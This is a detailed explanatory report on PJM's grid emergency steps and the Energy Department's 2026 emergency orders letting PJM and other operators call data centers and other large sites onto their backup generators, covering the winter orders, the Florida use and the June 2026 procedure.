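# The US Energy Department's July 2026 order on data center backup generators

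## How the PJM grid is kept in balance and what happens in a shortage

On June 30, 2026, as a heat wave pushed electricity demand in the eastern United States toward a record, the US Energy Department issued an emergency order to help prevent blackouts. The order allowed PJM Interconnection, which operates the country's largest power grid, to direct data centers and other very large customers to switch to their own backup generators as a last resort before blackouts. PJM warned those customers on July 2 and again on July 3 that it might tell them to switch, but it never did.

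### What PJM does

PJM coordinates the high-voltage grid in Washington, DC, and all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey west to Illinois and south to North Carolina. The power plants and lines belong not to PJM but to its members, which include generating companies, transmission line owners, and the local utilities that deliver power to homes and businesses. From its control rooms, PJM tells power plants how much to produce and checks that no line carries more than it safely can. It also runs the wholesale market where its members buy and sell electricity. In an emergency, members must follow PJM's instructions, including orders to cut off customers' power.

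Engineers measure all this in megawatts. A megawatt is one million watts, and it measures the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment, not the total a customer uses over a month. PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) forecast a summer peak of about 156,400 megawatts for a population of 67 million, or about 2.3 kilowatts a person, counting offices, factories and data centers as well as homes. At the peak, one megawatt therefore covers all the electricity use of about 430 people, and one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) covers that of about 430,000. PJM's June 2026 request to the Energy Department concerned "large loads", which are customers that draw 50 megawatts or more at one connection point. Most are data centers, and each draws at least as much as a town of 21,000 people.

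The grid stores very little energy, so power plants must produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. Generators across eastern North America spin in sync to produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, the extra load slows the generators and the frequency drops. If it drops far enough, automatic relays start to disconnect blocks of customers. At 57.5 hertz the power plants themselves trip offline, which deepens the shortage and can spread the failure across the region. Under Manual 13, the emergency handbook that PJM (2026) revised six days before the order, dispatchers should use every emergency step, including deliberate blackouts, before the frequency gets that low.

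Because plants break down without notice, PJM keeps more supply ready than customers need. This extra is the reserve. Part of it must be able to respond within ten minutes, and that part must be at least large enough to replace the biggest single source the grid could lose. At least half of it has to come from equipment already running in step with the grid. PJM also schedules a slower reserve, available within 30 minutes, and sizes it with a simple formula:

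reserve = forecast peak demand × (forecast error rate + outage rate)

Both rates are based on the previous three years. The first reflects how far PJM's forecasts have fallen below actual demand, and the second reflects how much generation has failed after PJM set its plan for the day. What PJM calls an emergency begins when these reserves run low, which can happen while every customer still has power.

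For summer 2026, PJM had about 180,200 megawatts of generation, 23,800 more than the forecast peak. Unplanned outages normally take out 12,800 megawatts in summer (Hanson, 2026, *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*). PJM had also prepared for an unlikely but plausible peak of 169,100 megawatts. With normal outages, PJM would be 1,700 megawatts short at that peak, before setting aside any reserve and without counting imports.

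### The steps PJM takes as supply tightens

PJM sorts its notices by urgency. It issues an alert a day or more ahead so that members can prepare. It issues a warning in real time, usually before an action, which requires an immediate response. The notices data centers received in July 2026 were warnings.

Some steps also carry an Energy Emergency Alert, or EEA. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory standards for grid operators, created this three-level scale so that neighboring operators would understand one another. According to PJM's public guide, an operator at EEA 1 has committed everything available and is concerned about keeping its reserves. At EEA 2 it can no longer meet expected demand in the ordinary way, though it still holds the minimum reserve. At EEA 3 it cannot hold even that reserve, and cutting off customers is imminent or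 under way. NERC requires that every generator able to run be online and demand response be in use before an operator requests EEA 3. The rule is reproduced in the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), the July 3 extension of the June order.

The main steps appear below in the order PJM considers most likely.

| Step | What it asks, and of whom | Alert level |
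|---|---|---|
| Hot Weather Alert, one or two days ahead | Owners of plants and lines put off maintenance and prepare staff and equipment | None |
| Maximum Generation Emergency / Load Management Alert, usually the day before | Plant owners report limits on their units and suspend risky tests; demand response customers learn that a call may come | EEA 1 |
| Pre-emergency demand response | Enrolled customers must cut their use of grid power | No change |
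| Emergency demand response | A second group of enrolled customers must do the same; PJM and utilities consider asking the public to conserve | EEA 2 |
| Maximum Generation Emergency Action | Plants run above their normal economic limit; PJM recalls exports and buys emergency power | No change |
| Deploy All Resources Action | Every plant that can run goes to full output immediately | EEA 2 |
| Manual Load Dump Warning | Utilities get ready to disconnect customers | EEA 3 |
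| Voltage Reduction Action | Utilities lower the voltage they deliver, usually by 5 percent | EEA 2 or 3 |
| Manual Load Dump Action | Utilities disconnect customers within five minutes | EEA 3 |

Dispatchers can skip steps or change their order. For instance, the Deploy All Resources Action is meant for sudden problems such as the loss of a large power plant, and may not be needed in a shortage that builds slowly over a hot afternoon. PJM declares an EEA 3 with the load dump warning, so an EEA 3 can begin and end without anyone losing power. In June 2026 PJM added a Backup Generator Warning and a Backup Generator Action to the sequence. According to the American Public Power Association, the Action would come only after PJM had exhausted generation and demand response, and before any voltage reduction or blackout.

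Many of the steps in the middle of the table rely on demand response. Customers volunteer for it, and PJM pays them to commit, up to three years in advance, to using less power when called on. Once enrolled, they must cut their use when called or pay a heavy penalty. Most deal with PJM through brokers known as curtailment service providers, which bundle many customers' commitments and sell them in PJM's markets. Customers have 30, 60 or 120 minutes to act, depending on how they signed up. PJM had about 7,800 megawatts of demand response under contract for summer 2026, equal to 5 percent of the forecast peak. It called on demand response six times in summer 2025.

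Some demand response customers reduce what they take from the grid by starting their own generators. Environmental law or a local permit may allow such a generator to run only in an emergency. PJM (2014) told federal regulators that it would exempt customers with this restriction from pre-emergency calls, so they wait for the emergency step. Backup generators were therefore already a small, voluntary part of PJM's emergency supply long before 2026.

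Voltage reduction cuts demand slightly because many devices draw less power at a lower voltage, and most people don't notice the change. PJM's guide, an older document, estimates the saving at 1,700 to 2,000 megawatts. In more recent tests, PJM measured a 0.7 percent drop in demand across the region, which would be about 1,100 megawatts at the forecast summer peak.

The final step is load shedding, which PJM calls "manual load dump". PJM decides how many megawatts to cut, and the utilities decide which customers lose power. Their plans must give priority to hospitals, police and fire stations, 911 centers, wastewater plants, telecommunications, and the gas facilities that power plants depend on. Where they can, utilities rotate the cuts, so one neighborhood gets its power back as another loses it. PJM divides the cuts among the zones that are short of power, and it is not allowed to black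 out one zone solely to make up for a lack of generation in another.

### Regional and local shortages

All the steps in the table deal with a capacity shortage, in which PJM as a whole has too little generation. An area can also run short because the lines into it can carry no more power, even when plants a few hundred miles away have power to spare. Lines heat up as they carry more current, and a line that exceeds its limit may fail and shift its flow onto neighboring lines. If the lines into Baltimore are at their limit, more generation in Illinois doesn't help. A plant near Baltimore has to start, or customers there have to use less power.

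On August 11, 2025, equipment failed at the Brandon Shores substation near Baltimore, and PJM ordered small cuts that took 20 megawatts of demand offline for about half an hour, according to a summary on RTO Insider's *voltage reduction action* page. The region had no general shortage of power.

PJM has a parallel set of steps for such cases, with "Transmission Security" in their names, including local versions of demand response, maximum generation, voltage reduction and load shedding. None of them triggers an EEA. *Manual 13, Emergency Operations*, a briefing for PJM's members (Dajewski, 2026), traces the difference to two of PJM's formal roles. PJM is responsible for having enough generation as "balancing authority" and for the lines as "transmission operator", and EEAs belong only to the first role. The EEA level is therefore a poor guide to how close any one city is to a blackout. This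 matters for July 2026 because Hanson places the difficulties behind the July 2 warning in three zones, those of the utilities BGE, Pepco and Dominion, which cover Baltimore, Washington and much of Virginia. Plant outages and limits on the lines both contributed.

### How a data center's backup power helps the grid

Even a brief loss of power can crash a data center's servers, so operators install both batteries and generators as backup. The batteries take over the instant grid power fails and need to last only until the generators start, usually in well under a minute. The generators, most of which burn diesel, can then power the building until their fuel runs out. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of PJM's request, described the equipment as largely "Tier 2", meaning diesel generators built to an older, less strict emission standard. Backup generators normally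 run only during tests and outages. An operator that knows in advance it must leave the grid can start them first and switch over without interrupting its servers.

Many of these generators cannot send power to the grid, but PJM doesn't need them to. Suppose demand is 160,000 megawatts and supply is 159,900. PJM can close the gap by finding a plant with 100 megawatts to spare, or by asking a data center that is drawing 100 megawatts to switch to its own generators, which lowers demand to 159,900. Customers' offers to use less power already compete with generators in PJM's energy market, where they can clear "in the same way as a generator", according to PJM's fact sheet *Demand Response* (2026). If anything, the reduction is worth slightly more, because some power from a distant plant is lost as heat on the way.

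A data center that switches to its backup generators relieves the grid only of the power it was drawing at the time, however large the generators are. A site with 150 megawatts of diesel capacity that is drawing 80 megawatts relieves the grid of 80. Location also matters. A data center almost anywhere in PJM can help in a regional shortage, but in a local one it has to be on the side of the overloaded lines that is short of power. There, it may help more than a new power plant somewhere else.

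Under PJM's Manual 13, a customer that keeps backup generators for its own use and stays out of the wholesale market can generally treat a request to run them as voluntary. But under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, if the Energy Secretary finds that an emergency exists, such as a sudden jump in demand or a shortage of electricity, the Secretary can order the generation and delivery of power that would best meet it. PJM's new backup generator procedure applies only when PJM has asked for a Section 202(c) order and the Energy Department has granted one.

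## January to May 2026: backup generators become an emergency resource

In July 2025 President Trump released America's AI Action Plan, which dealt with the power grid because AI data centers use so much electricity. The plan recommended using existing backup power to support the grid at times of peak demand and looking for new ways for large customers to manage their consumption when the grid is under strain. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright cited the backup power recommendation to justify *Order No. 202-26-06*, the Department of Energy's backup generator order for PJM.

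Wright took up the idea publicly on December 2, 2025, at a gas industry conference in Washington. He said the country had 35 gigawatts of backup generators, and that emission rules kept owners from turning them on. He wanted to use them for more than preventing blackouts. A grid needs enough power plants for its few busiest hours, and some of those plants run little for the rest of the year. If backup generators covered the busiest hours, existing plants could serve more data centers, and the country could avoid spending tens of billions of dollars on new plants. In Energy Connects' *US Eyes Diesel Generators to Meet Growing AI Power Demand* (2025), a Bloomberg story, Wright said generators could meet most of the coming data center growth, and that the administration was still studying "the right way to do it". Seven weeks later, with a winter storm approaching, he settled on emergency orders.

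### The 35-gigawatt estimate

The Energy Department has used the 35-gigawatt figure many times without explaining it. *Wright floats backup generators as grid fix* (Dabbs, 2025) reports that the department did not respond to a reporter's request for the underlying data. The following month, Wright said in the department's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026) that the government had "identified" more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation nationwide, but he did not list the sites or explain the method.

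The figure's scope is also unclear. Wright mentioned data centers and stores such as Walmart, while Dabbs named factories and hospitals as typical sites. Peter Adams, an environmental engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in The Laconia Daily Sun that comprehensive data on data centers' diesel generators is hard to find, but he found documents suggesting that data centers alone have at least 35 gigawatts. If so, a full count of data centers, stores, factories and hospitals should be well above that. The department may have left out generators that already run in demand response programs, or it may have undercounted.

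Wright's January order for PJM cites a NERC forecast that winter demand would rise by 20.2 gigawatts, or 2.5 percent. That implies total demand of roughly 830 gigawatts across the grids NERC oversees, so 35 gigawatts of backup generation would equal about 4 percent of it. The actual relief would be smaller, because generator capacity beyond what a site uses doesn't reduce demand on the grid. If the 35 gigawatts includes hospital generators, some of it is also capacity that Wright told grid operators not to use, at least at first.

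### Wright's letter of January 22

Wright wrote to the country's grid operators on January 22, 2026, the day before Winter Storm Fern began. In the letter, the Department of Energy's *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (2026), he asked them to notify the department if they expected an emergency, and said a phone call would be enough. He would then review the facts and, if he agreed, issue an order under Section 202(c) authorizing them to direct backup generators to run.

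Wright set two conditions. Grid operators could use the generators only as a last resort before declaring an EEA 3, after they had run out of other generation and demand response. They also had to take account of critical sites, a looser requirement. He wrote that it would be "inappropriate" to make places like military installations and hospitals run their generators early in an emergency, and he left grid operators to work out the order of priority with the sites.

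The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), a report for members of Congress, treats the second condition as a limit to noncritical sites. That is stricter than the letter, but it matches Wright's January 26 order for PJM, issued four days after the letter. The order exempted hospitals, defense and homeland security sites, first responders, 911 centers, air traffic control, water and wastewater plants, gas pipelines and similar facilities. PJM could use all other backup power, including batteries, at data centers and other large industrial or commercial sites.

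The letter departed from past use of Section 202(c). Between 2000 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department had used its emergency power either to order particular power plants to run or to connect the main Texas grid temporarily to its neighbors. It had not used the power to call on customers' own generators.

### The winter orders and the evidence of use

Seven grid operators and utilities asked for backup generator orders in January and February, and all seven got them. The table lists these orders and the one PJM received in May. The dates, which include extensions, come from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

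| Who received the order | In effect | Evidence that generators ran |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, the Texas grid operator | January 24 to 27 | No report of use |
| PJM | January 26 to February 2 | No report of use |
| Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas | January 26 to February 3 | No report of use |
| Florida Municipal Power Agency (FMPA) | January 31 to February 3 | Yes, with a detailed list |
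| Lakeland Electric, Florida | January 31 to February 6 | General statement about Florida only |
| Orlando Utilities Commission, Florida | January 31 to February 6 | General statement about Florida only |
| PJM | May 18 to 20 | No report of use |

The January 26 order required PJM to notify the Energy Department within one day if it directed any backup generators to run, and to list each one. The department's web page for the order, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), includes PJM's applications and the department's orders but no such notice. This is only weak evidence that PJM did not direct any backup generators to run, since PJM would have emailed the notice and the order did not require the department to publish it.

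The department's own publicity suggests more strongly that data centers in Virginia and Texas did not switch to their generators on a federal order. On February 6 it released a fact sheet, *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026), to show how much its emergency orders had achieved. The fact sheet describes the orders as a way to use backup power "if needed", and the only use it reports is in Florida. When the department announced PJM's next order in May, it again mentioned only Florida, though it would have had every reason to publicize use in Virginia or Texas.

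Wright said in GovCIO Media's *DOE Strengthened Grid, Cyber Defenses During Winter Storm Fern* that fewer than a million people lost power in the storm, almost entirely because ice brought down local poles and lines, and that generation had not failed. Data center generators can't deliver power through downed lines. The cause of the blackouts is further evidence that ERCOT, PJM and Duke Energy most likely never reached the point where the orders would have let them use backup generators.

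### What ran in Florida

Arctic air followed the storm south, and on the weekend of January 31 Florida had some of its coldest weather in decades. The Florida Municipal Power Agency (FMPA) supplies power to city-owned utilities and shares generation with Orlando and Lakeland through the Florida Municipal Power Pool. FMPA's slides for a February 12 board meeting, *GM Comments Super Bowl Fern Event, Outcome and Lessons* (2026), are the most detailed account of backup generators in use under any of these orders.

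On Sunday morning, February 1, the pool lost more than 1,200 megawatts of generation and declared an EEA 3. Monday looked worse because schools and offices that had been cold all weekend would need heat at the same time, before the sun was high enough for solar power to help. The pool expected demand of about 4,200 megawatts, the most its plants could produce if none failed.

Demand on Monday peaked at about 3,720 megawatts, 480 below the forecast. FMPA partly credited backup generators with a combined rating of 74.3 megawatts, 39.3 from its member cities and 35 from the supermarket chain Publix. Even at full output, they would explain only about 15 percent of the gap. Customers who put off using power between 6 and 9 a.m. accounted for some of the rest, and the forecast may have been too high. FMPA acknowledged having little data on how people use power in such cold. No large unit failed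 that morning, and the pool had power to sell to its neighbors. On these figures, the pool would have had about 400 megawatts to spare without the backup generators, though it could not have known that on Sunday night.

The Energy Department's figure for the same day is four times as large. According to its fact sheet, more than 100 local entities used about 300 megawatts of backup generation on February 2, and hundreds of Publix stores ran their generators during the storm. Both figures can be right, because FMPA counted only its own pool. A Winter Park official said in Winter Park Voice's *Winter Park Officials Report No Major Power Disruptions During Prolonged Cold Snap* that Publix put stores across the state on generators, but only three Florida utilities had backup generator orders. If the department counted Publix stores in other utilities' areas, some of its 300 megawatts were unrelated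 to those orders. The fact sheet has no breakdown that would show whether it did.

The department also called its backup orders "the largest demand response program in American history". That can only refer to the amount of backup generation the orders allowed, because PJM's contracted demand response for summer 2026 was 26 times the amount the department says ran in Florida.

Data centers played little visible part in Florida. Lakeland Electric's *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 42 diesel generators totaling 16.18 megawatts, the smallest rated at 30 kilowatts, all at the city's own water plants, wastewater plants and pumping stations. FMPA's list (2026) includes water plants, city halls, a school and Publix stores, and Orlando's also has water plants and Publix. Wright had exempted water and wastewater plants from the PJM order five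 days earlier, but in Florida they were among the main contributors, probably because the cities that ran the electric utilities often ran the waterworks too.

There is also no sign that these utilities forced private owners to switch. On January 28, three days before the order, FMPA asked its members to "consider" running their generators on Monday morning and to approach large customers that had their own (*Winter Weather Peak Communications*, 2026). It cited both strain on the grid and cost, since diesel had become cheaper than natural gas. The obstacle was the owners' permits. A generator that ran for too many hours could exceed its emission limits, or lose its status as emergency equipment and fall under stricter rules.

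FMPA therefore asked the Energy Department to waive those limits. Its *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) described the generators as "non-essential" customer equipment that its member utilities would coordinate. FMPA also wanted to use them earlier than Wright's letter had envisaged, during an EEA 2 or in some cases just before one, so that they would already be running when demand shot up. A hospital in Winter Park took part and cut its demand on the local grid by 1.4 megawatts, although hospitals were one of Wright's two examples of sites that grid operators should not call on early.

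The Energy Department is therefore right that backup generators ran in Florida in February, and the Congressional Research Service's October 2026 report is also right to call the extent of actual use "unclear". FMPA's figure is a sum of generator ratings, the department's total has no published basis, and some owners might have run their generators without an order. The Florida case suggests that cities and a supermarket chain will help if they are asked and the permit problem is resolved. It offers little evidence about whether a grid operator could make a private data center leave the grid on short notice.

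### The PJM order of May 18

On May 17, Michael Bryson, PJM's senior vice president for operations, wrote to Wright to ask for a new backup generator order by noon the next day (Bryson, 2026, *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*). He expected several days of unusual heat, with demand of about 135,000 megawatts on Monday and Tuesday evenings.

That was more than 21,000 megawatts below the peak PJM had forecast for the summer. But supply was also low, because owners take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance in spring to have them ready for summer. PJM expected 40,400 megawatts of generation to be out on May 18. Unplanned outages in summer are normally less than a third of that. PJM had already called plants and lines back from maintenance where it could, but it still projected reserves of less than 5,800 megawatts at Monday's peak, too little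 to meet its day-ahead requirement, and it had declared an EEA 1. Bryson was also worried about the lines that bring power into the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones, which also ran into difficulty on July 2.

Bryson went further than the January order by asking Wright to expressly allow local utilities to disconnect data centers from the grid. A utility could then make a data center run on its own generators by cutting its supply, without waiting for the data center's operator to act. PJM would do this only after using every other tool except voltage reduction and the reserves that steady the grid's frequency, but before cutting off any other customers. It wanted the authority for local emergencies as well as regional ones.

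Wright issued the order on May 18, and it ran through May 20. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026), covers "data centers and other major facilities" and states that PJM could call on its utilities to carry out the order. The announcement does not mention disconnection.

There is no sign that PJM used the May order. The Department of Energy lists only two documents for it, PJM's application and the order itself. The evidence is thinner than for January because the department published no fact sheet afterward in which it could have claimed success. But PJM could have used the generators only when it was close to cutting off customers, and low reserves at EEA 1 are several steps short of that.

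## June 2026: PJM writes a procedure for moving data centers to their own generators

When PJM asked for its May order, its only instructions for using such an order were in a short addendum to Manual 13, written on January 27 during Winter Storm Fern. PJM sent the addendum to its members, state regulators and data center operators with its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026). The addendum added backup generators to the emergency sequence but set no deadline for switching to them. Utilities' account representatives would contact the data centers, and PJM would move on to a load dump warning once the utilities reported that they had tried to reach them.

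Over the spring, PJM turned the addendum into Attachment O of Manual 13, which gives data centers 15 minutes to switch to their own generators. Members endorsed it on June 24. PJM asked for the order on June 27, and Wright issued it on June 30.

### Preparation and approval

PJM first had to find out how much demand data centers could take off the grid, and how fast. On April 9, in *Manual 13 Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure Summer Prep*, Hatch (2026) asked utilities to report by May 12 how many megawatts in each zone could switch to backup generators immediately, within 30 minutes, within an hour, or later. He also planned to simulate the switch in PJM's summer drill on May 19. But the drill's script, PJM's *2026 Summer Emergency Procedures Drill* (2026), goes from the Deploy All Resources Action at 11:15 a.m. to the load dump warning at 11:25 with no backup generator step between them.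 Dispatchers could have added the step on the day. If they didn't, PJM and the utilities may have gone into July without rehearsing it.

The Operating Committee, where members review changes to PJM's operations, approved the revised manual on June 4 with 12 objections, according to PJM's *Minutes, Operating Committee* (2026). The minutes don't list the objectors or their reasons. The vote covered the whole revision, so some objectors may not have opposed Attachment O.

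On June 24 the Markets and Reliability Committee endorsed the manual at their first discussion of it, with one objection. PJM's *Minutes, Markets & Reliability Committee* (2026) show that the committee heard several other proposals that day and postponed votes on them until its next meeting, on July 28. Slides for the June meeting still listed July 23 as the manual's effective date, but it took effect immediately. If the committee had waited, PJM would have had to rely on the January addendum during the July heat wave.

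Other preparations ran close to the deadline. Curley's *PJM Task List Impacts* (2026), dated June 9, was still proposing changes to the training tasks for utility and power plant operators. PJM added the new warnings and actions to its alert system on June 30, the day of Wright's order. On July 13, after PJM had issued both of its July warnings, Ofoegbu's *Emergency Procedures Roadmap* (2026) reminded users that they had to add the new warnings and actions to their profiles to get them by email.

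The June revision also created the Capacity Advisory, which PJM can issue up to five days ahead. PJM's early notices had depended on forecasts of extreme temperatures, but Dajewski, PJM's senior manager for dispatch, told members that shortages were now developing on days that didn't meet the temperature thresholds. He expected more such shortages as demand grew faster than supply. PJM issues the advisory when it forecasts that available generation will be close to expected peak demand plus reserves and scheduled exports. It can then call plants back from maintenance and warn neighboring grids to expect less power from PJM.

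### The steps in a regional shortage

Attachment O has separate instructions for a regional shortage of generation and for overloaded lines. For a regional shortage, PJM starts the day before by declaring an EEA 1 and notifying the Energy Department. It also posts a public notice that it may ask for a Section 202(c) order, so that utilities can contact data centers in advance. If Wright grants the order, PJM tells the transmission owners, the companies that own the high-voltage lines.

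On the day, PJM calls on demand response, asks the public to use less power, and declares an EEA 2. It tells the department whether it expects to fall short of its minimum reserve. It then takes its other emergency steps, through the Deploy All Resources Action, but doesn't lower the voltage yet. PJM counts the savings from a voltage reduction toward the reserve it keeps for a sudden breakdown, so using them to meet ordinary demand would leave it with less reserve if a large plant failed.

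The next step is the Backup Generator Warning, in which PJM calls the affected transmission owners over its All-Call system and tells each one how many megawatts of data center demand it may have to switch to backup generators. The transmission owners report how many megawatts can switch within 15 minutes. They also have the local utilities and electricity suppliers tell data centers to get ready.

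The 15 minutes start with the Backup Generator Action, when PJM calls the transmission owners, rather than when a data center gets the message. If a cooperative or city utility serves the data center, the message may have to go through another company first, which leaves the data center less time. By comparison, the fastest group of demand response customers gets 30 minutes. Dajewski said the short deadline was needed to avoid cutting off homes.

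PJM issues the load dump warning and declares an EEA 3 at the same time as the Action. In January, it had planned to wait until utilities had tried to reach the data centers. Under the June procedure, utilities prepare for blackouts while the data centers are switching, so they can act quickly if the switch doesn't free up enough power. Voltage reduction and load shedding come after that. In a fast-moving emergency, PJM can issue several steps at once, so the Warning doesn't guarantee data centers a set amount of time to prepare.

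When PJM cancels the procedure, the transmission owners tell the local utilities, which tell the data centers that they can return to grid power.

### Which data centers move first

In a regional shortage, PJM's control system calculates which zones are short of generation and divides the megawatts among them in proportion to their shortfalls. Manual 13 requires PJM to use all the data center demand in those zones that can switch to its own generators within 15 minutes before turning to zones with power to spare.

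A data center can therefore have to run on diesel because of a shortage in another zone. Attachment O does not include the protection against this that PJM's load shedding rules give customers. Dajewski told members that, as far as practicable, PJM would use all available backup generation across the region before taking further steps.

When a line is overloaded, PJM chooses where to move data centers to their own generators based on how much each area's demand adds to the flow on that line. Engineers express this as a distribution factor. If a data center has a factor of 0.4 for a line, taking 100 megawatts of its demand off the grid reduces the flow on that line by 40 megawatts. At a factor of 0.1, PJM would have to move 400 megawatts to get the same reduction.

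| | Regional shortage | Overloaded lines |
|---|---|---|
| What PJM is trying to maintain | Its minimum reserve | Safe limits on particular lines and equipment |
| Basis for the notice a day ahead | Forecast reserves | A study of expected flows on the lines |
| Energy Emergency Alerts | EEA 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| Who moves first | Data centers in zones short of generation, then those elsewhere | Data centers in the affected zones, by their effect on the overload |
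| Return to grid power | When PJM cancels the procedure | In stages, as conditions improve |

The January addendum attached EEAs to both kinds of emergency. The June revision removed them from emergencies involving lines, but the opening paragraph of Attachment O still allows PJM to use backup generators only after the EEA 1 and EEA 2 steps. Under a literal reading, PJM could never use the generators for a purely local emergency. PJM presumably means the corresponding local steps, because the detailed instructions would otherwise have no purpose.

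### An example with 300 megawatts

Suppose PJM has received an order and needs 500 megawatts of relief. Two zones are short of generation, one by 900 megawatts and the other by 600. The first zone has 60 percent of the total shortfall, so PJM assigns it 300 megawatts and the other zone 200.

At 4:00 p.m. PJM issues the Backup Generator Warning and tells the transmission owner in the first zone to expect to move 300 megawatts. The company has six data centers, each drawing 60 megawatts, that can switch within 15 minutes, so it reports 360 megawatts as available. It leaves out a seventh site, which is drawing 100 megawatts but would need 40 minutes. The six sites get ready to start their generators.

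At 4:30 PJM issues the Action, together with the load dump warning and an EEA 3. Attachment O has no rule for choosing among the six sites, so the transmission owner picks five and passes the instruction on to them. They have until 4:45 to switch to their generators. If the generators at one site fail to start, only 240 megawatts move off the grid, and the transmission owner can use the sixth site for the remaining 60. If the data centers together still can't provide enough, PJM lowers the voltage and then, if necessary, orders blackouts.

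By 7:00 demand has fallen, and PJM cancels the procedure. If all five sites came back at once, demand would jump by 300 megawatts. PJM's instructions call for bringing sites back gradually when the problem is overloaded lines but not when it is a regional shortage, although PJM and the utility would have good reason to do the same then.

### PJM drops the plan to disconnect data centers

A draft of Attachment O for the June 4 meeting shows PJM's edits to an earlier version of the procedure. In that version, utilities would disconnect data centers from the grid, either by remote control or by sending workers to open the equipment by hand, and the sites would then start up on backup power automatically. PJM replaced nearly all of this with instructions to communicate with data centers "so they can operate" on backup power. In the final manual, utilities no longer cut the supply, though the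 steps for overloaded lines still mention reestablishing "utility source power" afterward.

Only 18 days after Bryson had asked Wright to expressly allow disconnection, PJM was taking it out of its own procedure.

PJM hasn't explained the change. Dajewski told members on June 1 that PJM had met repeatedly with transmission and power plant owners over the previous three weeks and had incorporated their comments, so utilities may well have asked for it. They would have had a practical reason, since a data center that switches itself can start its generators before it leaves the grid. There may also have been a legal concern. In January PJM had told utilities to carry out the order "consistent with law" and had noted that state-regulated emergency procedures might need revising to match it.

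Dropping the wording didn't necessarily rule out disconnection, since a utility's authority to disconnect a data center would come from Wright's order or other law. But Attachment O has no instructions for a data center that refuses to switch. It also leaves out sites that need more than 15 minutes. Under the older wording, utilities would report how long each switch would take, as Hatch had asked in April, but under the final manual they report only what can switch within 15 minutes.

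In a smaller change, PJM dropped the draft's commitment to notify transmission owners directly before filing a request with the Energy Department. The final manual requires PJM to notify them directly only once it has the order, although PJM still posts the public notice beforehand.

The only utility comment attached to the draft came from Duquesne Light, which serves the Pittsburgh area. The company wanted a table of the megawatts available from each transmission owner and said it was unclear which customers counted as large loads. PJM declined to include the table because it expected the figures to change with each event.

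The draft has no comments from data center operators, and Dajewski's summaries of the consultation mention no separate meetings with them. In a different debate, over whether new data centers should agree to use less grid power during shortages, the industry wanted to keep backup generation as an option, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. That position is weak evidence about whether operators would accept a 15-minute deadline.

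### What counts as a large load

Duquesne had asked which customers to include, and PJM answered in a note in the manual. Until NERC approves a definition of "large load", PJM will use the term interchangeably with "data centers".

The note sets no minimum size. Attachment O doesn't include the 50-megawatt threshold that appears in PJM's request three days after the vote. Taken literally, the note covers a small data center that would barely help the grid but not a steel mill drawing 200 megawatts with its own generators. The January order had covered large industrial and commercial sites as well as data centers.

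PJM also lacked a settled list of the sites it might call on. On June 1 Dajewski said PJM was looking at ways to improve its tools for identifying backup generation at large loads. In July PJM's board proposed a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, which would track where they are and whether they have their own power supply, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. Because the registry would cover only new customers, PJM would still depend on utilities for information about the data centers already connected.

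## June 25 to 30: the forecast, the request and the order

PJM started preparing for the heat wave on Thursday, June 25, the day after its members endorsed Attachment O. At 11:30 a.m. it issued a Hot Weather Alert for its whole region, covering June 30 through July 3. Half an hour later it called power plants back from maintenance. Under PJM's *Maintenance Outage Recall* (2026), owners had until 12:01 a.m. on June 29 to end their maintenance outages. PJM would count any that continued after that as forced outages, the same category as breakdowns.

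The recall did not cover planned outages, which owners arrange further ahead. Dispatchers only asked those owners to estimate how soon their plants could return, and the estimates did not change the outages' official end dates, according to notices compiled in PJM's July operations summary (PJM, 2026). On July 9, Dajewski (2026) told members in *June Hot Weather Operations* that PJM and the transmission owners had also rescheduled or recalled work on power lines so that plants could deliver as much of their output as possible.

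### A rising forecast

PJM's forecast for Thursday, July 2, rose by about 5,400 megawatts in five days. The June 26 figures below come from the American Public Power Association, and the July 1 figure comes from The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Expected peak on July 1 | Expected peak on July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| June 26, 5 a.m. | 157,827 MW | 160,892 MW |
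| June 27, in PJM's request to Wright | 159,563 MW | About 162,860 MW |
| July 1 | Not reported | 166,304 MW |

PJM's summer demand record was 165,563 megawatts, averaged over an hour, and S&P Global dates it to August 2, 2006. In the June 27 request, Bryson told Wright that PJM was forecasting a "potential" all-time peak on July 2, although his forecast figure was 2,700 megawatts below the record. He said the forecasts were preliminary and could rise with the temperature. By July 1, the forecast was about 740 megawatts above the record.

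Even the June 27 forecast left PJM with little spare generation. After normal unplanned outages, PJM would have about 167,400 megawatts, which would exceed a peak of 162,860 megawatts by about 4,500 and a peak of 166,304 by about 1,100. These figures exclude imports and demand response, but they are consistent with Bryson's warning that PJM might miss its day-ahead reserve requirement. In May, PJM had judged projected reserves of just under 5,800 megawatts too small for a day with much lower demand.

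PJM spokesperson Daniel Lockwood nevertheless said that PJM expected to have enough generation for the week, and he attributed the high forecast to the heat (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026, *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid*). NERC's summer assessment was similar, with adequate supply expected but a thin margin in extreme conditions. According to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-32 Regarding Specified Resources* (2026), the companion order on power plant permits, which cites that assessment, PJM's expected reserve margin was 26 percent, but high demand and plant outages in such conditions could cut it to 3.8 percent.

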